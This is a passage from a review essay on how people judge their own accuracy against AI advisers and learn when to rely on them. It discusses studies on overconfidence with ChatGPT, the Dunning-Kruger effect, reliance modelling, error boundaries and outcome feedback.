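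For a typical participant's estimates of their own score, a was 0.54 and d was −0.14. The difference of 0.68 corresponds to a 66% chance of a correct answer, or about 8 questions out of 12. On questions about cities, participants attributed 0.79 more ability to the more accurate human players than to themselves, which raises the chance to 81%. They attributed 1.72 more to the equally accurate AIs, which raises it to 92%, or 11 questions out of 12. Kelly and colleagues report slightly larger gaps of 16 and 27 percentage points. On all four topics, participants attributed a larger advantage to the AIs than to the human players.

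Kelly and colleagues then compared three accounts of how people estimate another player's score:

- **Same as oneself:** people assume the other player has their own ability and finds the questions as hard as they do.
- **Different ability:** people assume the questions are as hard for the other player, but adjust for how much better or worse that player is on each topic.
- **Separate:** people estimate the other player's ability and difficulties without reference to their own.

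They fitted each account to a participant's earlier rounds and measured how well it predicted the next round. The table shows the average log probability that each account gave to people's actual estimates. Numbers closer to zero are better, and guessing at random among the 13 possible scores gives −2.56.

| Account | Other people, with feedback | AI, with feedback | Other people, no feedback | AI, no feedback |
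|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as oneself | −2.69 | −3.36 | −2.68 | −5.80 |
| Different ability | −2.00 | −2.18 | −1.89 | −1.72 |
| Separate | −2.13 | −2.13 | −2.07 | −1.77 |

The "same as oneself" account did worse than random guessing, especially for AI, so people did not assume that an AI was like them. The "different ability" account predicted best for other people, while the "separate" account was narrowly ahead for AI when people got feedback. Kelly and colleagues conclude that people's views of themselves matter less when they judge an AI, but this conclusion needs some caution because the "different ability" account was slightly better for AI too when people got no feedback.

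The raw estimates from people without feedback support the conclusion more directly. When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimates of other people, but their estimates of the AI stayed much the same however well they thought they had done. As a result, they expected the AI to beat them by a wide margin on sets they thought had gone badly, but rated it slightly below themselves on sets they thought had gone very well. If people fail to recognise when they would do worse than the AI, this is most likely to happen on tasks that feel easy to them.

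### Unaided skill and aided performance with ChatGPT

More recent research has asked people about tasks they did with a language model. In the first study of *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans attempted 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which US law schools use to select students. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem. Before and after the test, they estimated how many problems they would get right with ChatGPT, how many they would get right without it, and how many ChatGPT would get right alone.

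| Problems right out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (a separate sample) |
| Oneself with AI | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

The "actual" score without AI comes from 3,543 people who had taken the same test in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues (2021). If the two samples were equally able, participants overestimated their unaided skill by about two problems and their aided performance by three and a half. But they overestimated ChatGPT by even more, so they correctly ranked it well above their unaided selves. They even seem to have suspected that they added nothing to it, since they thought it would do at least as well alone as with them. (A few people must have given impossible estimates for ChatGPT, above 20, because the answers vary too widely otherwise. Subgroups without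 such answers gave similar averages.)

In a second study by Fernandes and colleagues, using ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so it didn't make them more overconfident. The study had 452 participants, who could earn a small bonus for estimating their own score accurately, and unlike the first study it included a group that worked without AI. The people with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and thought they had scored 17.1, while those without it scored 9.7 and thought they had scored 13.6. Both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four problems.

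People were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. In the first study, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each problem, and the average was 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. People who can barely tell which of their answers to doubt may know that ChatGPT is better overall and still not know when to overrule it.

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of this and related research, Koch (2026) argues that people who use AI judge themselves by the quality of what they produce with it. If so, their opinion of themselves would rise faster than their understanding. The first LSAT study gives little evidence that people's opinion of their unaided skill rises this way, because participants' estimates of what they could do without AI were the same before and after 20 problems with ChatGPT.

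Longer use may be different. Koch describes a field experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave 994 students access to tutoring systems based on GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice sessions but 17% worse than a control group when they later worked without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that students who practise with unrestricted access to a language model have failed to recognise such a decline. This error about their unaided skill could create a blind spot, because students keep the same opinion of their skill as it falls.

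*Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of AI support, and found that confidence matched accuracy best among those who had no AI support. In the second LSAT study, by contrast, people with and without AI overestimated their total scores equally, though the two studies measured different things. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on simple tasks more often than others predicted, but those who used it were not reliably faster and reported slightly more mental effort than those who did not (2.11 out of 7, compared with 1.99). Participants chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have found the tasks harder to begin with.

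### Do the least skilled people misjudge themselves most?

People who would do worst alone have the most to gain from an AI, but they may also be the most likely to overrate themselves. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning-Kruger effect, after a 1999 article by Kruger and Dunning. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) recounts their finding that people who scored in the bottom quarter placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. Kruger and Dunning suggested this happens because people need the same skills to recognise when they have done a task badly as they need to do it well.

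The pattern can also appear without any such deficit. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did on a 20-question test, so everyone guesses 13. Those who got 6 right overestimate their score by 7, and those who got 18 right underestimate theirs by 5. Luck adds to the effect, because some people with low scores are better at the task than they showed that day. Fernandes and colleagues cite Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) among those who argue that the Dunning-Kruger effect may be a statistical artefact. They also point out that large studies have replicated the pattern, but replication does not show what causes it.

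Fernandes and colleagues tried to separate a general tendency to overestimate from poor knowledge of one's own skill. In their model, a person's real chance of getting a problem right is Φ(θ), where θ is skill and Φ is the standard curve that converts a position on a bell-shaped distribution into a probability. The person's believed chance is:

Φ((θ + b) / σ)

A positive bias b raises everyone's estimates. A noise value σ above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones. For the earlier sample without AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. With those values, someone who gets 16% of problems right would expect to get 33%, while someone who gets 84% right would expect 76%. For people using ChatGPT in the first study, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01, so the same two people would both overestimate themselves, expecting 29% and 92%. Fernandes and colleagues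 conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI.

Part of the reason may be that ChatGPT made people's scores more alike. Fernandes and colleagues divided participants into four groups by score, and everyone in the top three groups got 14, 15 or 16 problems right. The 110 people in the lowest group averaged 10.8 and still overestimated their aided scores by more than the top group did (4.5 problems compared with 1.7). Yet before the test, even they expected ChatGPT alone to do better than they would without it (15.8 problems right compared with 11.3).

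### Overestimation and reliance

The studies so far in this section don't show whether people who overestimate themselves also reject good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people recruited online. Each problem had a short argument and a question about it with four possible answers. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on four of every six problems.

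After the first six problems, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly after receiving the AI's advice. He and colleagues counted anyone whose estimate was higher than their real score as overestimating themselves, and 101 of the 249 participants did so. This measures errors about aided performance only. The study did not ask people how they would have done alone, or how many problems they thought the AI had got right.

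| First six problems | Underestimated themselves | Were accurate | Overestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated themselves switched to the AI's answer less often than people who judged themselves accurately, which supported the researchers' first hypothesis. They also got fewer problems right. They scored 45%, but would have scored 67% if they had followed the AI every time.

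However, the causation could run the other way. If everyone guesses they got four out of six, someone who rejects the AI's good advice and gets two right counts as overestimating, while someone who accepts it and gets five right counts as underestimating. Both gave themselves the same score, so the difference in measured self-assessment comes from their different reliance on the AI. Overestimating one's score may well make people reject advice, but this comparison can't establish that.

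He and colleagues then gave about half of the participants a tutorial of four more problems. After each problem, this group saw the correct answer and, if they had got the problem wrong, an explanation of why. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four. The other participants did the same problems without feedback. Everyone then did six more problems with the AI's advice.

The second hypothesis, that the tutorial would improve self-assessment, also held. Among the 87 people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. Whether they used the AI better depended on how they had misjudged themselves:

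| | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Correct answers where they had first disagreed with the AI | 27% | 41% | 68% | 44% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 31% | 36% | 47% | 48% |

The third hypothesis was that the tutorial would make people's reliance more appropriate. He et al. consider it partly supported because the 50 overestimators improved somewhat, although none of their gains met the study's strict significance threshold (p < .0125). The 37 underestimators did significantly worse. The fourth hypothesis was not supported. Across all participants, neither the tutorial nor highlighting the phrases behind the AI's answer significantly affected reliance or accuracy in the last six problems.

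He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have led underestimators to feel superior to the AI, or to lose faith in it after seeing it make mistakes. In either case, they should have followed the AI less, but they switched to its answers just as often as before. People who took the tutorial also didn't change their trust in the AI on average.

Luck could also explain these results. On a test of only six problems, people who did better than they thought had probably been lucky, and people who did worse had probably been unlucky. Both groups scored closer to the overall average of 57% the next time, but we would expect that even without a tutorial. He and colleagues compared these people with their own earlier results, not with people who had made the same misjudgement and had no tutorial. The tutorial may therefore not have helped one group or harmed the other.

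People's knowledge of their own accuracy can improve, however. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts could delegate each prediction to an AI. Explanations of how the AI made its predictions brought the experts' confidence closer to their real accuracy.

### When the blind spot appears

Overestimating oneself is common in all this research, but it is not enough to produce the blind spot. People usually overestimate the AI as well, and the two errors can cancel out. Using the symbols of the reliance rule, a person wrongly ranks themselves above a more accurate AI when:

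(bH − H) − (bA − A) > A − H

People who would do worse than the AI wrongly believe they would do better only if they overestimate themselves more than they overestimate the AI, by a margin greater than its real advantage. In the first LSAT study, people overestimated ChatGPT more than themselves, so these errors could not have led them to rank themselves above it. In the 2015 business-school task, people who had seen only the model's errors overestimated themselves by 9 percentage points more than they overestimated the model. Its real advantage was about 4 points, so they wrongly expected to do better than it.

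Correcting people's inflated expectations of ChatGPT could make them stop using it, as with the woman's inbox tool. The people who took the LSAT problems without AI thought they had got 13.6 right, almost exactly what ChatGPT scores alone. If they had learned ChatGPT's true score but not their own, they would have seen no reason to use it, although it would have beaten them by four problems. Nobody has run that experiment. If the AI were more accurate, people would have to overrate themselves by more to wrongly believe they would do better than it.

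Weak performers may overestimate themselves more, as the Dunning-Kruger effect suggests, but the AI's advantage over them is also larger, so it takes a larger misjudgement to miss it. People who are only slightly worse than the AI can more easily think they are better than it, though they lose less by making this mistake. Feeling knowledgeable may be a separate risk. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a task reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less.

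People may also recognise that they would do worse than an AI on some topics but not on others. Kelly and colleagues found that participants expected an AI to be about equally good at everything, and expected this much less of a person, even though the AIs' real scores varied between topics about as much as the humans' did. When participants saw the less accurate AIs' scores, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including maths and video games, where they had already underestimated these AIs. Someone who learns about an AI this way could come to rank it below themselves on topics where it is better.

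## What do people learn when they decide repeatedly and see the results?

Participants in the 2015 experiments made a single bet, but people in some later experiments decided case by case, often hundreds of times. Steyvers and Kumar base the hopeful half of their proposal on these later experiments.

To follow the reliance rule, people may need to learn how the AI's accuracy changes from case to case, how their own accuracy does, or both. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave people an aid that was equally accurate on every case, so only their own accuracy varied. In *Beyond Accuracy*, by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), only the AI's accuracy varied. Both varied in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, by Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), where people identified objects in photographs with the help of an image classifier.

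### An aid that is better only on hard cases

In most of their experiments, Liang and colleagues showed participants displays of 300 moving dots. Some dots drifted together to the left or right while the rest moved in other directions, and participants had to say which way the group was drifting. In easy displays, 20% or 25% of the dots drifted together, and the typical participant got about 95% of these displays right. In hard displays, only 1% or 2% of the dots drifted together, and the typical participant got about 52% right, barely better than guessing.

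An algorithm could suggest an answer. It was right 70% of the time on easy and hard displays alike, and the researchers told participants so. (The "algorithm" was really a random draw that showed the true direction seven times out of ten.) Half the displays were easy and half were hard, so we can work out what each way of using the aid would score:

| Strategy | Easy displays right | Hard displays right | All displays right |
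|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the aid | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| Always follow the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follow the aid on hard displays only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

Someone who always followed the aid would do slightly worse than someone who ignored it. In the 2015 tasks, by contrast, the best strategy was to choose the model for everything.

In the first two experiments, the aid's suggestions appeared automatically and were right 70% of the time. In Experiment 1a, 55 psychology students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and in Experiment 1b, 32 students judged the dots. They practised on easy cases and saw the right answer after each one. They then worked through test blocks with no feedback, and in half of these blocks a suggestion appeared on half of the cases. On easy cases, suggestions raised accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points, and people's accuracy stayed far above 70%,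 so they must have overruled most of the aid's mistakes. On hard cases, suggestions raised accuracy by 13 points for mammograms and 4 points for dots, but people got just 59% of the mammograms and 60% of the dots right. They would have got 70% right by accepting every suggestion.

The aid in these experiments could suggest only one answer ("cancer" or "left", depending on the experiment), so participants may have treated the lack of a suggestion as information. The suggestions also came unasked, so the researchers couldn't tell when people wanted one. Experiment 2 fixed both problems by letting its 162 participants press a key during any of 480 dot displays, wait one second and see an arrow that could point either way. They asked for help on about 8% of easy displays and between 30% and 40% of hard ones. When they asked on a hard display, they nearly always took the advice.

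These participants were right on 95% of the easy displays and 61% of the hard ones, or 78% overall. That is halfway between the 73.5% they would have scored by never using the aid and the 82.5% they would have scored by following it on every hard display. They had learned where the aid was useful but did not use it there often enough to get its full benefit.

Whether this was a mistake depends on what they wanted. They could earn up to five Australian dollars in proportion to their accuracy, so going from 78% to 82.5% would have earned them about 23 cents more. Asking on every hard display would have added roughly two and a half minutes of waiting. Some participants told the researchers that they wanted to compete against the algorithm and saw its suggestions as a crutch. Liang and colleagues think others may have wanted to practise. All of these people used the aid less than they should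 have if accuracy was the only goal, but they didn't necessarily misjudge how good it was.

### What made people ask more often

Experiment 2 also varied what participants knew about their own ability. Half practised only on easy displays. The other half also practised on 80 hard ones, and saw the right answer after each and their total at the end. They got 53% of the hard displays right, and just one person did as well as the algorithm. The extra practice did not make them better at hard displays, but it did make them ask for help more often during the test, on 40% of hard displays compared with 30% among those who had practised only on easy ones. On easy displays, the two groups asked equally often.

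This result bears directly on the blind spot that Steyvers and Kumar describe. Before deciding whether to use the aid, everyone knew how accurate it was, but only one group had also seen how badly they did on hard displays without it. That group relied on the aid more, and only where it helped. The effect was modest, since even they judged most hard displays by themselves.

Telling people their scores during the test had no such effect. After each block of 80 displays, half of the participants saw their accuracy on easy and hard displays and how often they had asked for help. Across all participants, this feedback made no reliable difference to how often they asked. Among those who had practised on hard displays, people with feedback asked for help on 27% of all displays and people without it on 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had practised only on easy displays,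 people with feedback asked less often than people without it (15% compared with 24%). Liang and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants used the scores to follow their own progress rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm.

The scores were also poor evidence for that comparison. Someone who followed the aid on half of the hard displays and judged the rest alone would average 61% correct, midway between the aid's 70% and their own 52%. The summary would show only the 61%, which a participant could easily take as a sign that their eyesight was improving.

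In Experiment 3, the researchers tried to make the comparison with the algorithm unmistakable. All 65 participants practised on hard displays and saw the algorithm's scores beside their own after every block. About half were also told before the test that they could get 70% of the hard displays right by using the algorithm on those displays. For this group, the summary after each block also showed how much better or worse they would have done by following that advice.

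| Experiment 3 | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for help on hard displays | 56% | 47% |
| Asked for help on easy displays | 17% | 11% |
| Hard displays right | 65% | 63% |
| Easy displays right | 92% | 95% |

None of these differences between the groups was statistically reliable. There were some signs that the hint helped people do well sooner, since those who had it scored above 65% on hard displays in more blocks (4.2 out of six, compared with 3.3). In both groups, people asked for help on hard displays more often as the experiment went on, while their requests on easy displays stayed about the same. This is consistent with people learning where the aid was useful, although growing tired of the task could also have led them to ask for more help.

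The payment rule may have hidden some of the hint's effect. Participants earned two dollars for averaging at least 80% on easy displays, and three more for scoring above 65% on hard displays in any two blocks. Fifty of the 65 earned the full amount, 25 in each group. After their second block above 65% on hard displays, they had no financial reason to keep asking, and the summaries let them see when they had reached that point.

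Liang and colleagues also looked for the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues had found in 2015. Liang's team analyzed 73 people from Experiments 2 and 3 who had asked for help on at least one easy display in the first 20 trials, because people can see for themselves when a suggestion on an easy display is wrong. If early errors put people off, those who had seen the most errors should later have asked for help least often on hard displays. The data fitted this prediction poorly, and even people who had seen only wrong suggestions often kept asking for help.

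Liang and colleagues attribute this result to the stated accuracy of 70%, which they think had prepared people for mistakes. This is plausible, but they told everyone the figure, so they had no uninformed group for comparison. Most of the 73 people had also probably seen only a few suggestions by then, whereas participants in the 2015 business-school task saw 15 predictions in a row.

An overall impression of an aid can also affect how people use it when they don't need it. Liang, Donkin and Newell (2021), in *Is it auto or manual?*, compared a 70% accurate aid with an 80% accurate one in the same dot task. People with the more accurate aid asked for more help on easy displays, even though they could get about 95% of them right alone. In a second experiment with a shorter wait for advice, people looked at the advice more but also disagreed with it more often.

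### Inferring reliance when people see the advice first

When people have to ask for advice, we can see when they want it. But many tools show their answer along with the problem, without being asked. If the woman with the inbox sees the tool's verdict above each message and agrees with it, we can't tell whether she followed the tool or would have reached the same verdict anyway. Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to distinguish the two cases.

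Participants identified the object in each photograph from 16 options, such as a chair, a bear or a bicycle. The researchers varied the visual noise in the photographs from none to so much that people were close to guessing. An AI system suggested answers by shading the options, with darker shading where it was more confident. The researchers trained three versions of the system for different lengths of time. On average, version A was less accurate than people, B was about as accurate and C was more accurate. Each participant worked with one version, and nobody told them how accurate it was. They saw the correct answer after every photograph.

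In the main experiment, 60 people classified 192 photographs with the AI's suggestions shown alongside and another 64 with no AI. In a second experiment, 75 people classified each photograph on their own first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The second experiment shows directly when people switched, so it can be used to check the model, which uses data from the first.

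1. *Estimate what each person would do alone.* The model applies item response theory, which Kelly and colleagues also used, to the photographs without AI. Write θ for a person's chance of identifying a particular photograph correctly without help. Then log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s·a − d, where a is again ability, d is difficulty and s is the slope, which now differs between photographs. Every photograph appeared without AI for some participants, so the formula gives a value of θ even for people who saw it with AI. If a person gets it wrong, the model treats the 15 wrong options as equally likely, so each has a chance of (1 − θ) / 15.

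2. *Estimate how confident they would have been.* Participants rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. The model adds random noise to θ and compares the result with two cut-off points, which can differ from person to person. A result below the lower cut-off means low confidence, one above the upper cut-off means high confidence, and anything in between means medium.

3. *Define reliance as switching.* If a person's own answer matches the AI's, they keep it. If it differs, they switch to the AI's answer with probability α. This α is the reliance that the researchers want to find.

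4. *Add up the ways of agreeing with the AI.* When the AI is right, a person can choose its answer because they would have chosen it anyway or because they switched:

   P(chooses the AI's answer) = θ + (1 − θ)α

   When the AI is wrong, the person would have picked the same wrong answer with chance q = (1 − θ) / 15, so:

   P(chooses the AI's answer) = q + (1 − q)α

5. *Find the α that best explains people's answers.* The model estimates a separate α for each combination of the person's confidence (three levels), the AI's confidence (four levels) and the version of the AI. It does this for the average participant and for each individual.

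Suppose people working alone would identify a certain kind of photograph correctly 40% of the time, and that they choose the AI's answer 70% of the time when it is right. Then 0.4 + 0.6α = 0.7, so α, the rate at which they switch to the AI's answer when they would otherwise have been wrong, is 0.5. The 70% agreement rate is higher because it includes photographs they would have identified correctly anyway.

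The estimates show that people relied on the AI more when they were less confident, when the AI was more confident, and when the version they worked with was more accurate overall. The first pattern is partly built into the model. People seldom chose "medium", so Tejeda and colleagues required α to change in one consistent direction from low to medium to high confidence. The second experiment needed no such assumption, and people in it switched in much the same pattern. On answers held back for testing, the model reproduced the main trends but somewhat underestimated how much the AI had improved people's accuracy.

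### How close did people come to the best policy?

Whatever the combination of confidence levels, someone who follows the AI with probability α will on average be right at this rate:

accuracy = (1 − α)H + αA

Here H and A are the person's and the AI's accuracy on cases of that kind. The person should always switch if A is higher than H, because every increase in α then helps, and never switch if A is lower. Tejeda and colleagues searched through possible values of α and found that the best policy was all-or-nothing for each combination. This applies the reliance rule to groups of cases that a person can tell apart by how sure they and the AI seem to be.

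Tejeda and colleagues then generated policies by drawing each α at random between 0 and 1. The average participant's policy was more accurate than 97% of these random policies for version A, 87% for B and 92% for C, though a few individuals did much worse. According to Steyvers and Kumar, the results show that people's strategies did not differ substantially from the best ones.

The percentages don't establish that, because a person can outscore nine-tenths of random policies and still miss half of the benefit available from the aid. In the dot task, someone who followed the 70% aid on half of the hard displays and none of the easy ones would score 78% and gain half of the available benefit. If the rates of following the aid on easy and on hard displays were chosen at random, 91% of the resulting policies would score lower than 78%.

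People who saw version A's suggestions alongside the photographs got 57% right, which was better than either people or version A did alone. To do this, they must have used the AI's answers on some photographs and their own on others. With versions B and C, people got 62% and 68% right. They did well to rely heavily on these versions, but they would have been about as accurate if they had copied every suggestion.

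Version A's users could gain from a weaker AI because it did not always struggle with the same photographs as they did. On the noisiest photographs, the person was sure and the AI unsure, or the reverse, in roughly a third of cases. Participants were also well placed to notice when they were struggling. As Tejeda and colleagues point out, nearly everyone is an expert at recognising everyday objects and can tell when a picture is too distorted to make out. People checking invoices or reading scans may find it harder to tell when they are struggling.

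The model estimates one policy for the whole session, so it can't show whether people improved at this as they went. They could have trusted a dark shade over their own vague impression as early as the first photograph. But they must have learned something about the AI's overall accuracy during the experiment, since nobody had told them how accurate it was and they relied more on its better versions even when the AI displayed similar confidence.

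*Learning to Trust* (2026) followed people over time. Participants judged whether an AI was right, given its stated confidence. In one group, the researchers reversed the AI's confidence so that it misled anyone who took it at face value. Judgements became more accurate in all four groups, and improved most in the group with the reversed signal. This suggests people can learn how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy, even when the relationship is the opposite of what they first assumed.

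### Learning where an AI fails

If an AI's mistakes are unrelated to what a person finds hard, the person has to learn which cases the AI gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for what separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. In their example, a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else. A doctor who knows this can avoid the system's mistakes by relying on it only for other patients.

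Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn such patterns in a game set on a factory line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours went past, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press "Compute" to get the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and earned nothing for pressing "Compute". They saw the result after every decision.

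With these payments, accepting earns money on average only when Marvin's chance of being right is above 80%, because four gains of 4 cents cancel one loss of 16 cents. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so players couldn't rely on their own knowledge, and the only useful thing they could learn was when Marvin failed.

On average, players' earnings moved closer to the best possible over the rounds. One player's choices show how this can happen. Marvin gave wrong advice on every small circle. After an early loss, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles, but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones and losing money. Eventually the player overrode it on those too, then mistakenly accepted its advice on one more small red circle. From then on, the player overrode Marvin on all small circles and made no more mistakes. Most of this player's wrong decisions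 came before about the 45th round.

The player's first rule was too narrow. Others can be too broad, as when someone who loses money on a few small circles stops trusting Marvin on anything small. Bansal and colleagues varied the error boundary to see what makes the right rule easier to find:

- *Complexity.* Players earned more when Marvin's failures fitted one description, such as "red and square", than when they fitted either of two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider. A longer single description did not hurt. With the number of features held constant, players earned more when the description named more of them, which the researchers put down to the errors being more specific.

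- *Randomness.* In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the description and never on any others. Players found this harder than a perfectly regular pattern, but the share who made the right choice still rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and also on 15% of those that didn't. The share who made the right choice then stayed near 50% and hardly rose.

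Part of that last result was unavoidable, because even someone who knew the pattern perfectly would have misjudged Marvin on 15% of the objects. The payments also gave people less reason to trust Marvin. Accepting a recommendation outside the pattern earned a certain 4 cents in the regular version, but only 1 cent on average when Marvin was wrong there 15% of the time. Still, players could have been right about 85% of the time if they had known the pattern, and they were right only about half the time. A few scattered errors seem to have kept people from noticing a strong pattern, even though they saw the result of every decision.

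These findings probably make people look somewhat better at learning than they are. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove those who weren't trying, but this would also have removed people who tried and failed to find the pattern. Outside the game, people rarely have a "Compute" button, so they also need to know how good their own judgement is.

### What each experiment let people see

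Steyvers and Kumar discuss studies in which people learned the consequences of their decisions about whether to rely on an AI, but participants in these studies saw very different things. The table below compares what they saw and includes the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues for comparison.

| Experiment | How people learned the AI's accuracy | How people learned their own unaided accuracy | Results of relying on the AI |
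|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms and dots, Experiments 1a and 1b | The researchers stated it | Practice on easy cases only | None |
| Dots, Experiment 2 | The researchers stated it | Practice on easy cases, and on hard ones for half of the people | Own totals after each block, for half of the people |
| Dots, Experiment 3 | The researchers stated it and reported it after each block | Practice on easy and hard cases | Own totals after each block |
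| Photographs, advice shown at once | Correct answer after each photograph | 64 photographs without AI | After each photograph |
| Photographs, own answer first | Correct answer after each photograph | First answer to each photograph | After each photograph |
| Trivia | Scores after each set, for two-thirds of the people | Scores after each set, for two-thirds of the people | None, because nobody chose whether to rely on the AI |
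| Factory game | Result of each round | Not needed | After each round |

In Experiments 1a and 1b, people used the aid selectively without seeing the results of using it. They knew how accurate it was and could tell easy cases from hard ones. This suggests that people need some way to compare an AI's accuracy with their own before they can rely on it flexibly, but that they don't have to get it by seeing the results of their own reliance decisions.

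Of the experiments in the table where people chose whether to rely on an AI, only Experiment 2 with the dots randomly assigned some people to get information about their results and others to get none. It found no overall benefit from this information, but it was a weak test of outcome feedback because people saw only block totals that combined their own answers with the aid's. Tejeda and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues gave much better feedback, but to everyone, so their experiments can't show what people would have done without it.

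*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examines the role of feedback more directly, with one experiment that showed people the correct answers and another that did not. People who saw the answers adjusted how much they relied on a language model's advice after only a few interactions. The researchers predicted that people who did not see them would distinguish less sharply between more and less helpful advisers. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people received an AI's recommendations without feedback and, as a group, showed no learning over time. This fits the prediction, but the study used a different task, so the lack of feedback may not explain the result.

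In the dot, photograph and factory experiments, researchers inferred what people learned from how they behaved, so the results can't show whether people were updating beliefs or just repeating what had worked. To tell the difference, researchers need to ask people what they believe as they go along. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) analyses an experiment that did this with 240 participants, who decided whether to use an AI on ten problems in each of three tasks. After each problem, they saw whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

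All of this learning took place under favourable conditions. People saw dozens or hundreds of similar cases in a single session, each with a definite right answer, and any feedback on a case came within seconds. The woman with the inbox may find out that an invoice was forged weeks later, after judging hundreds of other messages. If she uses several tools, she may not remember which one classed it as genuine. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) recreates this difficulty in a game where players have to work out from late results which of several AI advisers was at fault. Prompt feedback doesn't guarantee learning either. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, described by Liang and colleagues, people departed from a helpful rule more often when they received feedback than when they didn't.

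## Why can experience fail to correct people's beliefs?

Seeing results can make people less willing to use good advice. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to judge from a student's report card, which showed three grades, whether the student had made the honours roll. They gave participants a rule that was right 70% of the time: answer yes if the card shows two or more As, and no otherwise. According to Liang and colleagues, the researchers warned one group that most people can't do better than 70% and that those who try do a lot worse.

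Most participants departed from the rule anyway, and scored lower than they would have by always following it. They departed from it more often when they learned the right answer after each card than when they didn't. A lack of information can't easily explain this, because participants knew how accurate the rule was, and learning whether a student had made the honours roll also showed them whether the rule had been right.

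*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes another experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which participants took a baseball quiz and then picked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They saw each player's batting figures and where his team had finished. They also knew that always picking the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. People who did well on the quiz were more confident than those who did badly, but they followed this rule less and picked fewer winners. These high scorers may have overrated their own judgement or just enjoyed using it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not try to change anyone's confidence.

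### Hunting for exceptions

People who follow the honours rule see it fail on about three cards in ten if they get feedback, and never if they don't. Each failure can prompt them to look for an explanation, such as that this student had two As but also a D. Arkes and colleagues suggested that feedback makes people more likely to change strategy after a wrong answer. This makes sense when a perfect strategy exists. But when the best available strategy is right only 70% of the time, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the strategy is bad or is a good one failing at its expected rate.

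Departing from the rule is costly unless a person can pick out the cards on which it fails. Suppose someone follows the rule on a share f of the cards and does the opposite on the rest, chosen at random. Then:

accuracy = 0.7f + 0.3(1 − f)

If a rule is right on 70% of cards, people who always follow it will get 70% right. If they follow it on only 70% of cards, to match how often it is right, they will get 58% right. Psychologists call this habit probability matching. To do better by departing from the rule, a person has to find a kind of card on which it is wrong more than half the time.

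Chance produces many false exceptions. Suppose the cards fall into ten recognisable patterns, a person sees each pattern three times, and the rule is right 70% of the time on all ten. The rule then has a 22% chance of failing at least twice on any given pattern, and a 91% chance of doing so on at least one of the ten. Nearly everyone who looked for an exception would therefore seem to find one, and following it would make them less accurate. Without feedback, they would not see the rule fail and so would have no failures to explain.

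The same habit of looking for a pattern in the AI's mistakes helped players in Bansal and colleagues' factory game, because there was one they could find. But people can't tell from the first few errors whether an AI's mistakes follow a pattern.

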